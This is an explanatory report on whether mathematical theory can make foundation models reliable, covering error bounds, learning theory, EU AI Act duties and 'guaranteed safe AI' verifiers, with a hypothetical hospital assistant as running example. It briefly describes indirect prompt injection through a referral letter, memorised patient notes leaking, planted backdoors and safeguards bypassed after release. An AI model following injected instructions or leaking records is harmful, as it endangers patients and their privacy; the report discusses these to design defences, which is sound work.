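# Mathematical foundations of reliable artificial intelligence: whether theory can fix the failures of foundation models in safety, security, privacy and fairness

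## What reliability means for a foundation model, and what a guarantee is

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Language models, which produce text, are the main kind. People use foundation models in medicine, law, education and finance, where the models give unsafe answers, are open to manipulation by outsiders, leak pieces of their training data, and serve some groups of people worse than others. Mathematicians and computer scientists who work on the foundations of reliable artificial intelligence study which of these failures a proof can rule out, under what assumptions, and what must be given up to do so.

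"Reliability" has no settled meaning in this field. Kutyniok (2025), in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, treats problems with safety, security, privacy and biased decisions as a single lack of reliability. This report also uses the word broadly, to cover safety, security, privacy and fairness in a system's behaviour. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, reserve the word for accurate, consistent and robust performance, and put fairness, privacy and security under "responsibility". Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, follows the older engineering usage, in which reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure, for a stated use and under stated conditions. Under that definition, a program that often makes harmless errors is unreliable but not unsafe.

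### A network is a function

The building block of a neural network is the artificial neuron. It takes a list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, subtracts a threshold $b$ (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed activation function $\rho$, typically the one that replaces negative numbers by zero:

$$x \mapsto \rho\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j - b\Big), \qquad \rho(t)=\max\{0,t\}.$$

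With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4. The inputs 1 and 4 give −3, which the activation function turns into 0. Many neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A network of $m$ layers is therefore a long composition,

$$f_\theta(x)=T_m\,\rho\big(T_{m-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(T_1(x)))\big), \qquad T_k(z)=W_k z-b_k,$$

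where $W_k$ is the table of weights in layer $k$ and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Nothing else is in it. A network, as Kutyniok points out, is a purely mathematical object, and that is why anyone can hope to prove things about one.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out:

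$$P_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{i} P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The program generates text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Today's language models arrange their layers in a more elaborate pattern, called the transformer, but each model is still a function with weights.

Training chooses the weights. The developer takes $N$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, picks a loss function $\ell$ that measures how far an output is from the desired one, and looks for weights that make the average loss small:

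$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

The usual training method is gradient descent. A computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. For a language model, the loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0 for a token predicted with certainty and about 4.6 for one given a probability of 1%.

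A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence of reliability by itself, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore also measure the loss on a test set held back from training. If that loss is low too, the network generalises, meaning that it does well on new examples from the same source. The test result no longer applies when the data in use differ from the training and test data, which is called distribution shift. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example from Kenya. An assistant flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. A likely cause is that most medical text comes from places at lower altitudes.

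Yang and colleagues list three common ways to adapt a model after this first round of training: putting instructions and examples in its input, training it further on examples of the wanted task (fine-tuning), and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to a score for each output. The same model can then summarise contracts in one office and triage patients in another. But the average used in the original training was taken over text prediction in general, not over the cases a particular user cares about.

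### A hospital assistant and its four failures

A hypothetical hospital builds an assistant on a language model to read patients' records, answer clinicians' questions and rank patients for appointments. Similar systems exist. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) reports that ChatGPT for Healthcare had an integration with the record system Epic by September 2026.

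Suppose the assistant answers 99% of the hospital's test questions correctly and the hospital starts using it. Safety fails when a doctor asks for an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys and the assistant gives the dose for a healthy adult. Security fails when the assistant recommends a drug because it follows a hidden instruction in a referral letter in the patient's record. Privacy fails when a clerk types a name and an appointment date and the assistant, which the hospital fine-tuned on its own notes, continues with sentences from that patient's psychiatric history. Fairness fails when the assistant's ranking places patients who need an interpreter too low more often than it does other patients.

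All four are compatible with the 99%. An average error of 1% can be an error of 0% for 95% of patients and 20% for the other 5%, because $0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$. More generally, if the average error is at most $\varepsilon$, the error within a set that makes up a share $p$ of all cases can be anything up to $\varepsilon/p$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the model can be wrong on every case in a set that makes up 1% of cases or less.

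Safety is mostly about small $p$. If the kidney question comes up once in 100,000 questions, getting it wrong every time adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the average error, and a random test of 10,000 questions has a 90% chance of missing it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million queries. It also reports that rare errors cluster. On one family of school arithmetic problems, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, occurred with the fraction 2/7. A tester who finds such a cluster can sample there and needs fewer queries (up to 156 times fewer in the paper's experiments), but a user whose work involves it gets the failure repeatedly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues,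 2025) warns that a model handling billions of requests can produce dangerous outputs that never appeared in a small trial.

Measured reliability also depends on what is averaged. In the Kenyan clinics, physicians reviewed 1,469 answers from an assistant that ran on GPT-4o in 2024. Agweyu and colleagues report that 99% of the answers agreed wholly or mostly with local guidelines. But an answer that mostly follows the guidelines can still include bad advice, and 115 answers (7.8%) contained a recommendation that the reviewers thought potentially harmful. Six of these were wrong or unsafe doses. Clinicians adopted this advice fully or partly in 67 cases, though follow-up found no injury to a patient. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues found that freely available models gave highly variable antibiotic doses for kidney patients, often at odds with the literature.

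In security, an opponent chooses the input. Random test questions contain no hidden instructions, so attacked cases make up a share $p = 0$ of the test, and the average test error puts no limit on the error in those cases. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack on the hospital assistant as indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text from an outside source, such as an imported clinical note, as an instruction. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports that injected instructions succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated consultations, although they arrived through the conversation rather than a record. A useful claim about security has to cover every input the opponent can produce.

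Privacy is different again because it concerns the influence of one record on the trained model. The average loss doesn't measure this influence and may even be misleading, since a passage that the model reproduces word for word has a loss close to zero, so memorising it improves the training average. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 378,035 notes and then gave it only what an appointment reminder might contain: a patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice. In 95.9% of attempts, the output included verbatim text from that patient's notes. About 36% of the memorised text was template wording that revealed nothing, and a deployed product could leak less because the experimenters had not removed names from the notes or trained the model as a chat assistant. *Memorization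 in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) counted 3,192 items of protected health information in 10,000 outputs of another fine-tuned model. A definition of privacy has to compare two training runs, one with the record and one without it, and require that the resulting models be hard to tell apart. Differential privacy states this requirement mathematically.

A single average cannot show whether a model is fair, because fairness depends on how errors differ between groups. The relevant groups may be ones nobody thought to check, a problem that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls "hidden stratification". In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to spot enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. It classified 87% of test images correctly. When they split the images by recorded attributes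 such as sex, race or type of view, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94%. An algorithm that searched for groups found one with 61% accuracy, in which the network classified almost every heart as enlarged. The algorithm used the network's predictions to form the groups, so this is better evidence of a hidden failure than of unfairness towards any recognisable set of people.

The evidence is more direct for rankings. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* compared the urgency that models assigned to emergency patients when only the demographic description changed. On a scale where 1 is most urgent, Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, gave Black men an average of 2.71 and Asian men 3.10. If the description is medically irrelevant, at least one of those numbers is wrong. A model can also achieve a low loss on the wrong target. *AI Triage in Primary Care* describes algorithms that used the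 cost of care as a stand-in for illness and gave Black patients too little priority, because unequal access to care had distorted the costs. People also dispute which comparison between groups is right, since some reasonable criteria conflict.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement that a named property holds for a stated range of cases, under stated assumptions, with a stated chance of error. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the core of it as

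$$D, M \models P,$$

which reads: given assumptions $D$ about the data, the model $M$ satisfies the property $P$. For ordinary programs the assumptions describe the program's environment, and the property typically holds for all inputs. Wing doubts that "all" is the right range for a learned model, which only has to work on data of the kind that the world produces. Somebody must then describe that kind of data in advance, including data nobody has seen, and Wing asks how one could come to trust such a description.

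A calculation for the hospital assistant shows all the parts of a guarantee. The hospital draws 3,000 dose questions at random from daily use, and a pharmacist checks the answers and finds none wrong. If the true error rate were 0.1% or more, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be at most $0.999^{3000}$, just under 5%. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

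- The property is an error rate below 0.1% on dose questions.
- The range is dose questions as they arise in this hospital, taken as a whole. No single question has a guarantee.
- The assumptions are that the questions were independent draws from actual use, that neither the use nor the model changes afterwards, and that the pharmacist made no mistake.
- The chance of error is 5%. It is the risk that the sample was a lucky one, and has nothing to do with the 0.1%.

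Zhao questions the assumptions most strongly. If test cases depend on one another, 2,000 observations can provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones, and a software update can invalidate the result. The probability of failure also depends as much on the user as on the model, because it is a sum over all possible requests, each weighted by how often it occurs in use. A kidney ward and a sports clinic with the same assistant can therefore have very different failure rates.

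The pharmacist's test yields an average-case statement. A worst-case statement covers every member of a set $X$:

$$\text{average case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\le\varepsilon, \qquad\quad \text{worst case: } \; \max_{x\in X}\,\ell(f(x),y)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}$ is the average over cases from the distribution $D$ and $y$ is the right answer for $x$. The worst-case bound implies the average one for every distribution on $X$, including one that an opponent picks. The converse fails, for the $\varepsilon/p$ reason above. Worst-case statements are not always hard to get, however. The hospital could put a short conventional program between the assistant and the screen, which looks up every drug in a table and blocks any dose above the maximum. A programmer can prove that no such dose gets through, whatever the assistant writes, provided that the table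 is right and the program recognises every dose in the text. But the property has become weaker. A dose below the general maximum can still be far too high for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

### Stability

One worst-case property comes up so often that it has its own vocabulary. A function is stable if small changes of input cause only small changes of output. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the largest factor by which $f$ can magnify a change, that is, the smallest number $L$ for which

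$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{for all } x,x',$$

where the double bars measure distance. Suppose the assistant turns a blood value into an urgency score with $L=2$, and patients with a score of 7 or more see a doctor the same day. A patient with a score of 7.5 keeps that place under any measurement error smaller than 0.25, because the score can then move by less than 0.5. Every network of the layered form above has a finite $L$. Often it is too large to be of use, and attackers exploit this with adversarial examples, inputs that they alter slightly so that the model errs.

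Stability is also not always desirable. "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character, and an assistant that treated them alike would be dangerous. Wing gives the example of a dent in a car door, which should not affect a system that detects cars on the road but should greatly affect one that inspects them at the factory. A stability guarantee therefore depends on a decision, made outside the mathematics, about which changes count as small.

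### Four positions

Researchers draw four conclusions about what to do. Some mathematicians, including Kutyniok, hold that only a deep mathematical understanding of how networks learn and decide can make them reliable. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" want developers to prove that a whole system, not just the network inside it, meets a specification, an exact description of what the system must and must not do. Others read theorems of logic and computability as showing that full reliability is impossible. The title of *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reflects this view, since Π₁ is the logicians' symbol for a claim about every one of infinitely many cases. Engineers in the tradition of Zhao and of Bloomfield and Rushby (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024) would pursue reliability through realistic testing, safeguards around the model and institutions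 that check both, and Bloomfield and Rushby add that testing alone is not enough.

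## The case that reliability needs a mathematical theory of learning

In many branches of engineering, a designer can calculate in advance how large an error may become, but developers of neural networks mostly cannot. In *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, Kutyniok (2022) writes that finding a suitable network is slow, that training is delicate and relies on trial and error, and that there is no bound on the error of the result. Kutyniok attributes the unreliability of neural networks to this lack of theory.

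The argument starts from the fact that a network is a mathematical object. Its error has three parts, each studied in an established branch of mathematics, and bounds on all three would guarantee a limit on the total error. Legal duties such as explaining a decision also need exact definitions before anyone can certify that a system fulfils them.

### Three parts of the error

Suppose that every patient record $x$ has a right urgency score $g(x)$, and the hospital wants a network that computes it. The risk $R(f)$ of a network $f$ is its average squared error over all possible records. The empirical risk $\hat R(f)$ is its average squared error over the training examples. The developer picks an architecture (the number and size of the layers), which fixes a class $\mathcal N$ of possible networks, and training selects one of them, $f_0$. Then

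$$R(f_0)\;\le\;\underbrace{\hat R(f_0)-\inf_{f\in\mathcal N}\hat R(f)}_{\text{optimisation error}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\sup_{f\in\mathcal N}\big|R(f)-\hat R(f)\big|}_{\text{generalisation error}}\;+\;\underbrace{\inf_{f\in\mathcal N}R(f)}_{\text{approximation error}},$$

where inf and sup stand for the lowest and highest values in the class. The approximation error is the error of the best network that the architecture allows. The optimisation error is the amount by which training misses the lowest possible training error. The generalisation error comes from the largest gap between training error and true error for any network in the class. This gap counts twice because the proof uses it twice, once to get from the true error of $f_0$ to its training error, and once to get from the lowest training error back to the lowest true error.

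If the best network has an error of 0.005, training ends 0.002 above the minimum, and the gap is never more than 0.004, then the trained network's error is at most 0.002 + 2 × 0.004 + 0.005 = 0.015. The inequality holds for every network and every training set, but the three numbers are hard to find.

### What mathematicians know about each part

Approximation is the best understood part of the theory. The universal approximation theorem, which goes back to work by George Cybenko in 1989, states that networks with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, to within any tolerance everywhere on that set. But the theorem doesn't limit how many neurons this takes or show how to find the weights.

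Kutyniok also cites the sharper result that, if the function has $d$ inputs and $s$ continuous derivatives, a network with $C$ non-zero weights and biases can achieve an error of the order of $C^{-s/d}$. Halving the error then takes $2^{d/s}$ times as many weights. With $s=2$, that is 32 times as many for 10 inputs and $2^{500}$ times as many for 1,000 inputs, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A language model that processes a patient's record takes far more than 1,000 numbers as input and still works quite well, so real tasks must have some helpful structure that this theorem leaves out. Kutyniok lists the success of networks in high dimensions among the field's open problems. The function $g$ is an idealisation too, because a discharge summary has many acceptable wordings.

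The optimisation error depends on the loss landscape, in which each position is a choice of weights and the height is the training loss. If the landscape is a single bowl, gradient descent provably reaches the bottom. The landscape of a neural network can have many valleys and saddle points, where the slope is zero, so gradient descent could get stuck where the loss is still high, though in practice it usually doesn't. Part of the explanation concerns overparameterised networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the training examples. Kutyniok reports that their landscapes tend to have no bad local minima, only whole surfaces of points with the lowest loss.

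As of 2022, most results on optimisation covered shallow networks. The theory's setting also differs from that of large models, since a model with billions of weights and trillions of training tokens has fewer weights than examples. The hospital's fine-tuning on its own notes is closer to that setting, but a perfect training loss there may only mean that the model has memorised the notes.

Generalisation is perhaps the hardest of the three. A classical bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of networks can fit under every possible labelling. With $m$ training examples, and with probability $1-\delta$, the gap between training error and true error is at most about

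$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal N)+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For a VC dimension of 10,000 and a million examples, the classical bound is about 0.1. For a VC dimension of a billion, it is about 32, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Yet large networks often generalise well. In experiments, as the number of weights grows, the error on new examples first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then falls again. This "double descent" curve shows that the classical bound is far too pessimistic for some large networks, but it is an observation and doesn't replace the bound. One line of explanation, which includes the "universal law of robustness", is that training favours smooth solutions. Kutyniok notes that researchers have proved error bounds in many settings, though often specialised ones.

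### What a complete set of bounds would add

If mathematicians found good bounds on all three parts for the hospital's assistant, those bounds would limit its average error on data like the training data. Because this is an average, it would not cover rare questions or attacks. Kutyniok accepts that robustness to small input changes needs separate study.

The pharmacist who checks 3,000 random answers can already estimate an upper limit on the network's average error without knowing anything about the network. So a theory of learning has to offer something that a test does not. It might let a developer choose an architecture or a training method in advance, by calculation.

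A better argument concerns cases that no test has sampled. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda for the Alignment Project of the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out this argument. Training data fix a model's behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere. Which one the model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences introduced by its architecture, training method and data order. If the hospital opens a children's ward, these biases will affect what the assistant does there, and last year's test result will be of little help in predicting it. A theory that linked training choices to behaviour on unfamiliar inputs would be valuable even if it never improved on the pharmacist's 0.1%. The three-part inequality does not provide this link, because it assumes the same distribution of data throughout.

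### Legal duties and exact definitions

Kutyniok's last step concerns the law. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act require "high-risk" systems to come with instructions that enable users to interpret their outputs, and to be designed so that human operators can understand how they work. Suppose a patient asks why the assistant gave them a late appointment. The hospital could list the three blood values that affected the score most, describe the smallest change to the record that would have moved the patient up, or print a justification generated by the assistant. These explanations can conflict, and a phrase such as "sufficient transparency" doesn't specify which of them is enough. Kutyniok expects companies to choose whichever reading suits them economically, and argues that automated certification therefore requires a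 mathematical definition of terms like "Right to Explanation".

*Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2024) distinguishes three demands. Algorithmic transparency means that lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people can see the factors that determine a decision. Algorithmic accountability means establishing who is responsible for harm. The right to explanation entitles an affected person to know all the relevant factors and their values in that person's case. Accountability and the right to explanation both depend on transparency, and none of the three has a widely accepted technical definition. The paper proposes defining transparency by whether a given type of computer can solve a problem with guaranteed accuracy, which is also the source of Kutyniok's interest in analog hardware. Boche and colleagues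 concede that this definition may not fit general tasks, or decisions under uncertainty where right and wrong are unclear, and much clinical work involves such decisions.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) calls any rule that demands "full explainability" without an acceptable level of error mathematically contradictory, because an explanation much simpler than the model must get some cases wrong. The paper also applies this criticism to the AI Act, but Article 13 requires sufficient transparency, not full explainability, so it is vague rather than contradictory. A formal definition would remove the vagueness, but somebody would still have to decide whether it captures the law's purpose.

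Most of these duties do not apply yet. The Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for many stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, which applies to the hospital assistant if it is high-risk because it counts as a medical device.

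Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, conformity assessment procedures and official guidelines. This gives Kutyniok some support, because the legislators postponed duties that nobody had yet specified in technical detail. But a technical standard can consist of required tests, documents and human checks, without any theorems.

### Who has taken up the programme

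Peter Grindrod, a mathematician at Oxford, made a similar case in February 2026 in *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*. Grindrod objects to treating mathematics as something to "bolt on" to a finished system for error analysis, and calls it the scaffolding of intelligent systems. The comment is partly a plea for British investment in the field, and Grindrod helps lead a research hub that works in it.

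Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech accepts that intuition is useful but holds that rigorous principles emerge "only when you write them down mathematically". According to Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, he made the remark in connection with a *Nature* paper he co-wrote on why language models give false answers. The paper led to a practical proposal for scoring the models differently. This is a modest example of theory changing practice, and it did not require a full theory of learning.

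UK AISI is the most explicit about what is missing. It wants a "concise, predictive theory" that connects the small updates of training to the abilities and failures of the finished model, and it describes a significant gap between real training runs and the simplified ones that theorists study. Some of its open problems would matter to the hospital. One is whether anyone can put an upper bound on how fast further fine-tuning erases a model's safety training. Another is how bad a mistake an attacker with given limits could cause, from a typo in a discharge note to a hundredfold overdose. UK AISI also asks for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware of frontier models, because existing proofs often concern idealised learners that no computer could run.

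Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, announced the newest institution, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), in September 2026, less than two months after winning a Fields Medal. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports an initial US$10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and a plan to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester starts in January 2027, so there are no results yet. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will skip peer review when necessary and publish ideas quickly as lecture notes or blog posts.

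Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, calls mathematics critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely and reproducibly. Kutyniok would agree, but their aims differ. Tsimerman's priority is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The central question is how to determine from the numbers inside a network what it has learned and how it makes decisions, rather than how to bound the errors of present-day models.

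### Objections and replies

Theory in this field has mostly followed practice, which counts against this position. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* describes how mathematics and statistics once guided machine learning but now struggle to explain its latest successes. The mathematician Boris Hanin, quoted some years ago in the engineering magazine JPT, compared neural networks to steam engines, which pulled trains before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics. That theory, when it came, applied to engines of every kind. Grindrod counters with cases where mathematics came first, such as public-key cryptography and modern control theory.

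Cryptography is also the model for RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, whose founders include the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. Early ciphers were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security exactly and invented schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. But cryptographers design a scheme so that a proof is possible, whereas a neural network's weights come from training and mathematicians have to find a proof afterwards. The steam engine is therefore the closer comparison for today's models, and cryptography is the closer one for the future systems that RESI hopes to make safe by design.

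Theory may also catch up faster than it used to. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at the start-up Resolution directed AI agents to translate the resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, into the proof-checking language Lean. Singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of the loss landscape affects generalisation, relies on this theorem. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced some 600,000 lines. The theorem was old, and checking its proof does not put a bound on any network's error. If proofs become this cheap, the remaining difficulty is knowing which statements about networks are worth proving, and Tsimerman told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet".

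A second objection is that understanding how models learn doesn't guarantee that they are reliable. Researchers have measured scaling laws, which relate a model's average loss to its size and to the computing power used in training, and UK AISI wants to know what mechanism produces them. A full explanation would still predict only average loss, not whether a model gives the right antibiotic doses for kidney patients. Some supporters of theory aren't aiming for guarantees. In Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?*, "theory" means finding measurable quantities and describing their patterns mathematically, as in physics, rather than proving theorems. Developers could use that kind of knowledge to avoid bad training settings and so make failures rarer, but Kutyniok's programme needs the theorems as well.

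The last objection is that other safety measures deserve priority. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better theory, especially in the short term. Tsimerman replies that the problem needs "all hands on deck". Gowers, a mathematician who sits on MAISI's scientific advisory panel, adds that if mathematicians lowered the probability of human extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The 0.1% is an assumption, and nobody has shown that mathematical work would have an effect of that size. A treaty would slow the arrival of new models but would not change the doses that the hospital's present assistant gives.

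## The case for proving whole systems safe

Kutyniok and Tsimerman want to understand what happens inside a network. Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" think developers can make AI safe before they have that understanding, by also proving properties of the system in which the network runs. The network can stay a black box if the proof covers everything it might output, or if a checker examines each output before anyone acts on it.

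*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the framework. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Wing, whose own work they count as part of the same family. They want developers of powerful AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and they argue that tests alone cannot show that a system meets them. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Tests can also miss flaws that nobody planted. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

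Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. But that theory was about the bridges themselves, so the example supports Kutyniok at least as much as it supports them.

### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe system has three components besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

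The hospital could use all three to prevent the overdose for a patient with failing kidneys. Once a drug's average level in the blood has settled, it equals the dosing rate $D$ divided by the clearance $c$, the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. Suppose that healthy adults clear 6 litres an hour and this patient clears somewhere between 1.5 and 3. The world model is the formula together with that range. The specification is that the level must not exceed 10 mg per litre. For every dose that the assistant proposes, the verifier calculates the worst case:

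$$\max_{1.5\,\le\, c\,\le\, 3}\frac{D}{c}=\frac{D}{1.5}\le 10 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad D\le 15 \text{ mg per hour}.$$

The verifier rejects 60 mg per hour, the dose for a healthy adult, because it could take this patient to 40 mg per litre. The calculation does not depend on how the network arrived at the dose. The hospital's table of maximum doses, which checks only the text of an answer, would have allowed 60 mg. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between specifications about outputs and specifications about outcomes, and the second kind requires a world model. A dose of zero would pass the verifier's check, so the hospital would also have to specify a minimum.

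The verifier need not always deliver a proof of perfect safety. The framework also accepts a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as the computer spends more time on it. The world model and the specification can be more or less rigorous too. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would give if somebody succeeded in building it:

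| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known science | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
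| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Logical rules that rely on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None: the specification must hold in every possible world | Modular rules that AI writes and people audit in full |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
| 7 | – | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |

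The dose check would be at level 3 on both scales if pharmacologists have audited the formula and the range. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and requiring the specification to hold in each case. If a nurse might give every dose twice, the hospital's limit falls from 15 to 7.5 mg per hour. A dose that low is safe but may be too little to treat the patient, so a world model that allows for every mistake can make the assistant useless.

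One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must itself have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody may be able to read or audit the AI's model, and that model only has to be good enough for one dangerous plan to work, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan. Their last reply is that every safety method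 relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. This is true, and it makes the assumptions easier to criticise, though no more likely to be correct.

### ARIA's programme

The most ambitious version of this approach came from ARIA, the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where David "davidad" Dalrymple was a programme director. His *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out three beliefs for the agency to test. The first is that society will need new technology to certify that powerful AI systems controlling physical equipment do what they should. The second is that mathematical proof is a better foundation for this than testing, which will be too unreliable because such systems may exploit situations that no human has experienced. The third is that people will eventually be able to build human-auditable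 models of all the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on.

As evidence that testing falls short, Dalrymple cites Go programs that play far better than any human but still have surprising weaknesses. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods, which Dalrymple takes as a sign of neglect. Dalrymple concedes that formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible", but says people could probably use such an AI to develop precise problem statements and then solutions that can be certified.

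The funding programme Safeguarded AI grew out of these ideas. In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved *Mathematics for Safe AI* into a broader area named "Trust Everything, Everywhere". According to the agency's note on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the original beliefs still hold, the full remit continues for future programmes and seed funding, and the change affected no active funding. The third belief remains far from anything researchers have demonstrated. The large machine-checked proofs of late 2026 needed models of processors and operating systems, which are much simpler than a hospital ward.

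### Proofs about weights and proofs about software

Two very different kinds of theorem can support a claim that a system is safe. One kind concerns a model's weights. It has the form "for every input $x$ in the set $X$, the output $f_\theta(x)$ is acceptable", and its proof has to track the computation through every layer. The best-known examples are robustness certificates, which cover small changes to an input. In 2023 Dalrymple noted that such methods had begun to work for some networks with more than a hundred million weights, but large language models have many times more, and the calculations quickly become infeasible as networks grow. Any further training changes the weights and requires a new proof.

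A theorem about the software around a model treats the model as an unknown. It has the form "for every text the model could write, the system does not do $Y$". Its difficulty depends on the size of the surrounding program, not the size of the network, and it remains valid when the hospital replaces the model with a newer one. Formal verification, the use of machine-checked logic to prove that a program meets its specification, was developed for ordinary software like this.

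### A gate around the hospital assistant

Suppose the hospital wants a proof that no record leaves the system without permission, whatever text the model writes. A filter that scans the answers for patients' names cannot provide this, because the model could describe a patient without the name or spell the name backwards, and nobody can list every disguise. What the hospital can control is which records the model reads and where its answers go. It puts an ordinary program, the gate, between the model, the records and the users. The gate follows three rules:

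- Before each session, it looks up whether user $u$ may read the record of patient $p$. If so, it starts a fresh copy of the model and gives it that record and the user's messages, and nothing else.
- The copy has no network connection, and the gate deletes it at the end of the session together with everything it stored.
- The copy's answers go to the screen of user $u$ and nowhere else.

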